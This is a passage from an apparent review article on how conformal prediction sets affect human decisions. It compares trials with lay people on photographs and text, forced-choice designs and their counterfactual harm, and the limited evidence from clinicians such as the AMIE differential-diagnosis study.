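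In a test with 60 people and 15 photographs, accuracy was 76% with the variant and 67% with ordinary sets. The researchers again chose the photographs. For 12 of them, both sets included the right label and the variant's set was shorter. For the other three, the variant left the decision to the person and the ordinary set omitted the right label. The test therefore shows how much this approach can help when it works as intended, but not how often it would.

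### Does it help that the length varies?

Unlike a list of fixed length, a conformal set gets longer when the model is less certain. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) tested whether people benefit from this. Cresswell's group also tested whether sets help some groups of people more than others.

For this preregistered randomized trial, the researchers recruited 450 people online and assigned 50 to each combination of three tasks and three displays. Participants named the object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, the emotion in an online comment, or the type of thing a name in a sentence refers to, such as an athlete or an award. They saw no suggestions, the model's three most probable labels, or a RAPS set. The researchers measured how often the three labels included the right answer, calibrated the sets to the same coverage,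 and told participants what that coverage was.

The last two columns of this table give the gain in accuracy as a multiple of the typical spread between people:

| Task | Model's top label right | Stated coverage | Average set size | Gain over no help | Gain over three labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 83.3% | 94% | 1.68 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Emotions | 67.2% | 92% | 2.49 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Names | 91.1% | 98% | 1.82 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

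All six gains were statistically significant. For emotions, people with sets were right 59.1% of the time and people with three labels 55.4%.

The result is good evidence that a set is more useful than three labels with the same coverage, but the reason is less clear. The three-label display showed neither the model's ranking nor its probabilities, so people couldn't tell which label the model ranked first. A set with one label does show this, and sets helped most when they held one label. Some of the gain may therefore come from seeing the model's top label, which an ordinary program would display. No group saw the top label with its probability, so the trial didn't test whether a set is better than that.

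Cresswell and colleagues recruited another 150 people for two follow-up tests. When they made the sets for emotions slightly longer, averaging 2.77 labels, accuracy was 56.9% instead of 59.1%, a difference small enough to be chance. When they replaced the object model with one whose top label was right only 61.1% of the time, sets helped much less, and fewer of them had a single label.

### Making people choose from the set

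People who are free to ignore a list have to judge when to trust it. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, remove that judgement by requiring people to choose a label from the set. If a set is empty, they can choose any label. Leaving empty sets aside, the accuracy of a person with this system is

accuracy = coverage × share of right choices when the set includes the true label

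Shorter sets leave fewer wrong labels to choose from, which raises the second term, but they omit the true label more often, which lowers the first. Suppose a person is right 76% of the time with no help:

| Coverage | Right choices when the true label is in the set | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (all labels) | 76% | 76.0% |
| 95% | 90% | 85.5% |
| 90% | 94% | 84.6% |
| 80% | 97% | 77.6% |

With these invented figures, 95% is the best of the four coverage levels. Someone who gains more from shorter lists might do better at 90%. The method therefore sets coverage by testing different thresholds with the people who will use the system and keeping the one that gives the highest accuracy.

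With 120 calibration cases there are 120 possible thresholds, and testing each one would take a great many answers. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez avoid collecting most of them by assuming that a person who picks the right label from a set would also have picked it from any shorter set that includes it, and that a person who misses it would also have missed it in any longer set.

The search starts with the middle threshold. If the person answers correctly, they would also have been right with any shorter set that included the true label and wrong with any that didn't. If they answer incorrectly from a set that includes the true label, they would also have been wrong with every longer set. If the set omits the true label, every shorter set does too, so they would have been wrong with those as well. Each answer therefore determines the results for at least half of the remaining thresholds,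 and about seven answers are enough to cover all 120. The program repeats this with new cases and drops any threshold that is clearly worse than another.

Choosing the threshold by its results invalidates the ordinary average guarantee, so the method relies on Vovk's guarantee for a specific threshold.

An earlier version of this system had been tested only on simulated experts. For the new study, researchers collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people recruited online, who sorted 1,200 distorted photographs into 16 categories. The model's top label was right for 84.8% of the photographs, and people without help were right for 76.0%. For each photograph, the researchers tested every set that the calibrated model could produce. In one version people had to choose a listed label, and in the other they could also select "Other" and give any label.

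At every useful coverage level, people were more accurate when they had to choose from the prediction set than when they could also choose "Other". According to Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, people with the "Other" option gave fewer right answers when the set omitted the correct label than wrong answers when the set contained it. But their count of wrong answers includes people who chose a wrong label from the set, which can also happen without the "Other" option. It doesn't show how many people were wrong because they chose a label outside a set that contained the correct one.

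The study supports the assumption about shorter sets, at least on average. People were more often right when the set was shorter and still included the true label, except on photographs so easy that almost everyone was right anyway. The study had no group that saw the top label with its probability.

### Right answers that a forced choice rules out

Higher average accuracy can hide a cost. When a set omits the true label, a person who would have given the right answer alone can't give it. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, call this counterfactual harm. Under the same assumption about shorter sets,

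harm = share of cases in which the person is right alone and the set omits the true label

Before introducing the system, a hospital could estimate how often the model's sets would leave out a correct diagnosis that its clinicians would have made unaided. It could do this by comparing the clinicians' unaided diagnoses of past cases with the model's sets for the same cases. It could then use conformal risk control to limit how often this happens. With 99 past cases and a limit of 5%, the sets may leave out such a diagnosis in at most four cases. With a limit of 1%, they may not leave one out in any of the 99.

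Straitouri and colleagues tested this on the distorted photographs with five models. Every threshold that shortened the lists caused some harm, and a 1% limit on harm ruled out the thresholds that gave the highest accuracy. The results were similar with real answers from the forced-choice study.

A set that includes the right answer can also do harm, if a wrong label in it persuades the person to change their mind. The assumption rules this out. Under a weaker assumption, Straitouri and colleagues could give only a lower and an upper bound on the harm, and the gap between the bounds was often large.

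Skilled people have the most right answers to lose when a set omits the true label. Suppose this happens for 5% of patients, regardless of whether the clinician would have recognized the label. A clinician who is right 90% of the time would lose 4.5 right answers per 100 patients, and one who is right 60% of the time would lose three. The more skilled clinician also has fewer wrong answers for the system to correct.

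The measure counts all wrong answers equally, which is a serious limitation in medicine. Requiring dermatologists to choose from the model's list could prevent them from diagnosing melanomas that the list omits. A separate threshold for melanoma would reduce this problem. Letting dermatologists override the list would remove it, but in the study of photographs, doing so lowered accuracy.

### Length, time, trust and the model's own accuracy

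| Study | Sets compared with | Accuracy with sets | Accuracy with the alternative | Model's top label right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Top label with probability | 66% | 63% | 58% |
| Babbar and colleagues | Top label without probability | 76% | 76% | 67% |
| Cresswell and colleagues, emotions | Three labels without probabilities | 59% | 55% | 67% |

(The last column describes the images or comments that people saw. The first two figures follow from the way the researchers selected the photographs.)

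Only the first row compares a set with one label and a confidence. The set's three-point advantage comes from a deliberately difficult mix of photographs, and the confidences were raw softmax values. Calibrated confidences might help people see when to doubt the top label, particularly on the altered images, where the softmax values were least reliable.

The studies agree that shorter sets are easier to use. The best evidence comes from the forced-choice study, because it showed different people sets of different lengths for the same photograph. In Zhang and colleagues' study, accuracy on hard ordinary photographs was 74.2% with sets averaging 8 labels and 52.8% with sets averaging 51.5, but this evidence is weaker because the photographs with longer sets were probably harder to begin with.

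Sets don't reliably save time. In the trial by Cresswell and colleagues, people given sets were clearly faster at classifying names, but their speed didn't differ significantly for objects or emotions. Zhang and colleagues found that people given sets or ten labels took slightly longer than people given one label or no help.

People tend to choose a label from the set even when the true one is missing. In Babbar and colleagues' study, they did so 93% of the time when the set contained only wrong labels. Participants in Cresswell and colleagues' trial chose a label from the set in 92% to 99% of cases, close to the coverage they had been told about. They may have trusted the sets about as much as they should, but this doesn't show that they chose a label outside the set when the true one was missing.

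Higher trust may not mean that people value sets more. Zhang and colleagues asked participants how much they would pay to keep their display for another 16 photographs. The averages were $1.78 for sets, $1.84 for ten labels and $1.70 for one label, too close to show a preference.

People with sets beat the model alone on some tasks but not others. They did better on the objects shown for 0.22 seconds, but so did people without any help. On emotions and names, they would have been more accurate if they had always accepted the model's top label. Zhang and colleagues found that people with any of the displays beat the model on the full mix of photographs, but not on the easy ones, which the model always got right. Human judgement helped most where the model was weak, and a clinic can't easily tell in advance which cases those are.

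### The nearest evidence from clinicians

In research on conformal sets, clinicians have mainly judged the sets' content. In Kontogeorgis and colleagues' study of chest X-ray reports, radiologists decided which reports were acceptable. In Hagos and colleagues' cervical screening study, four experts labelled the test images. Neither study measured whether anyone made better decisions with a set.

*Hybrid Decision Making via Conformal VLM-generated Guidance* (Banerjee, Sayin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a clinical decision, but it uses language models in place of doctors. A classifier analyzes a chest X-ray, and conformal risk control determines which of 14 findings to flag. A medical language model then writes arguments for and against each flagged finding, and the simulated doctor accepts or rejects the finding. The arguments are meant to discourage doctors from simply accepting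 flagged findings.

The simulated doctors did better with the arguments than with the image and flags alone. Their F1 score, which combines the share of real findings they accepted with the share of accepted findings that were real, rose from 47.1 to 50.8 for GPT-4o-mini and from 42.3 to 48.9 for Qwen3-VL-8B. However, the program was allowed to miss 45% of a patient's findings on average, and the simulated doctors could not add the ones it missed. With a limit of 10% to 15%, the program would have narrowed the list very little, flagging 11.6 of the 14 findings on average.

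A set's coverage doesn't prevent a reader from dismissing the right diagnosis, as the results for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) show. Nine of the 500 test images showed one, and the program flagged eight of them. Both simulated doctors rejected all eight after reading the arguments. Real radiologists might well have done better.

The best-known experiment in which clinicians used a model's list of possible diagnoses tested AMIE, a Google language model for diagnosis. McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, gave 20 clinicians 302 difficult cases from published reports. The clinicians first wrote a differential diagnosis without help, then revised it using search engines and standard references, with or without AMIE.

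Clinicians using AMIE listed the right diagnosis among their first ten in 51.7% of cases, against 36.1% without help. Clinicians who could search are a fairer comparison, since they also had a second chance at the case, and they listed it in 44.4%. AMIE alone listed it in 59.1%, so the clinicians using AMIE left out some right diagnoses that the model had suggested. The model dates from 2023, and current models are much stronger.

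Unlike a prediction set, AMIE's list shows clinicians which diagnoses the model ranks highest. Its length doesn't come from a threshold calibrated on past patients to include the right diagnosis at a chosen rate, so a short list doesn't mean the same thing as a short prediction set. Clinicians could also question the model, and the study scored the lists they wrote, not a final diagnosis or treatment. The study shows that clinicians can take good suggestions from a list, but not whether a coverage guarantee would make the list more useful.

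An older study suggests the same. Straitouri and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Jain and colleagues of a Google tool that lists possible skin conditions, also without a conformal guarantee. The tool improved physicians' and nurses' diagnoses in one of every eight to ten cases.

*Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* measured agreement between pathologists with and without a single AI prediction and its confidence score. When the model's confidence was high, the predictions raised agreement from a kappa of 0.73 to 0.81. When it was low, agreement hardly changed (0.52 and 0.53). This suggests that the pathologists gave less weight to uncertain predictions, as they should. But agreement also rises when everyone follows the same wrong prediction, so higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean higher accuracy. Neither this study nor the 2025 study of 259 clinicians,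 whose AI hid its uncertain predictions, tested prediction sets.

### From everyday photographs to patients

Two of the results from lay people probably carry over to clinicians. Long lists take effort to read whatever their subject, and people who see a plausible list may stop looking beyond it. The size of these effects could be quite different, because an experienced clinician may notice more quickly that a list is wrong, or may have less to gain from a good one.

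A list also serves a different purpose in the two settings. Most people recognize a minivan once they see the word, so with 1,000 labels a list helps by reminding them of the right one. A list may help in the same way with rare genetic diseases, because a doctor who hasn't thought of a disease can order a test after seeing its name. But a dermatologist looking at a dark spot has already thought of nevus and melanoma, so a set with both names adds little.

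In the experiments with photographs, the participants had no information that the model lacked, apart from their general knowledge of the world. A clinician also has the patient's history and examination, which is a reason to expect more benefit from combining the clinician's judgment with the model's, and more harm from forcing the clinician to choose from the set. These experiments can't measure either effect.

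Cresswell and colleagues also balanced their data so that every label was equally common, and they treated all wrong answers as equally bad. In a clinic, some diagnoses are rarer than others and some errors do more harm, so sets could raise overall accuracy while increasing the number of missed cancers.

Participants in that trial also practised on 20 examples and saw the right answer after every response, so they could learn how far to trust the sets. A clinician may wait months to learn the true diagnosis, or never learn it if the patient goes elsewhere.

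The advantage on unfamiliar images is the least certain to carry over to medicine. It depended on the sets growing long enough to include the correct label. For the hard altered photographs that participants saw, the sets included it 90% of the time, and Zhang and colleagues report that this rate stayed around 80% in other samples. Medical sets don't always grow in this way, as the kidney disease study showed.

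A trial with clinicians would need at least three groups: no help, the top label with a calibrated probability, and a set. A fourth group with both a set and probabilities would show whether the set adds anything. The cases should be an unselected sample of real patients, including those whose sets miss the diagnosis, with extra cases of dangerous diseases analysed separately. The trial should also record what the clinicians would do next, since a larger set might lead to more biopsies without improving the diagnosis.

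Such a trial would need about 4,000 readings for each display, or 100 clinicians reading 40 cases each, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference like the one between 63% and 66%. That assumes the readings are independent. Readings by the same clinician tend to be similar, so the trial would need more, although showing every group the same cases would reduce the number. A trial focused on missed melanomas would need thousands of readings of melanoma cases alone to detect a similar difference.
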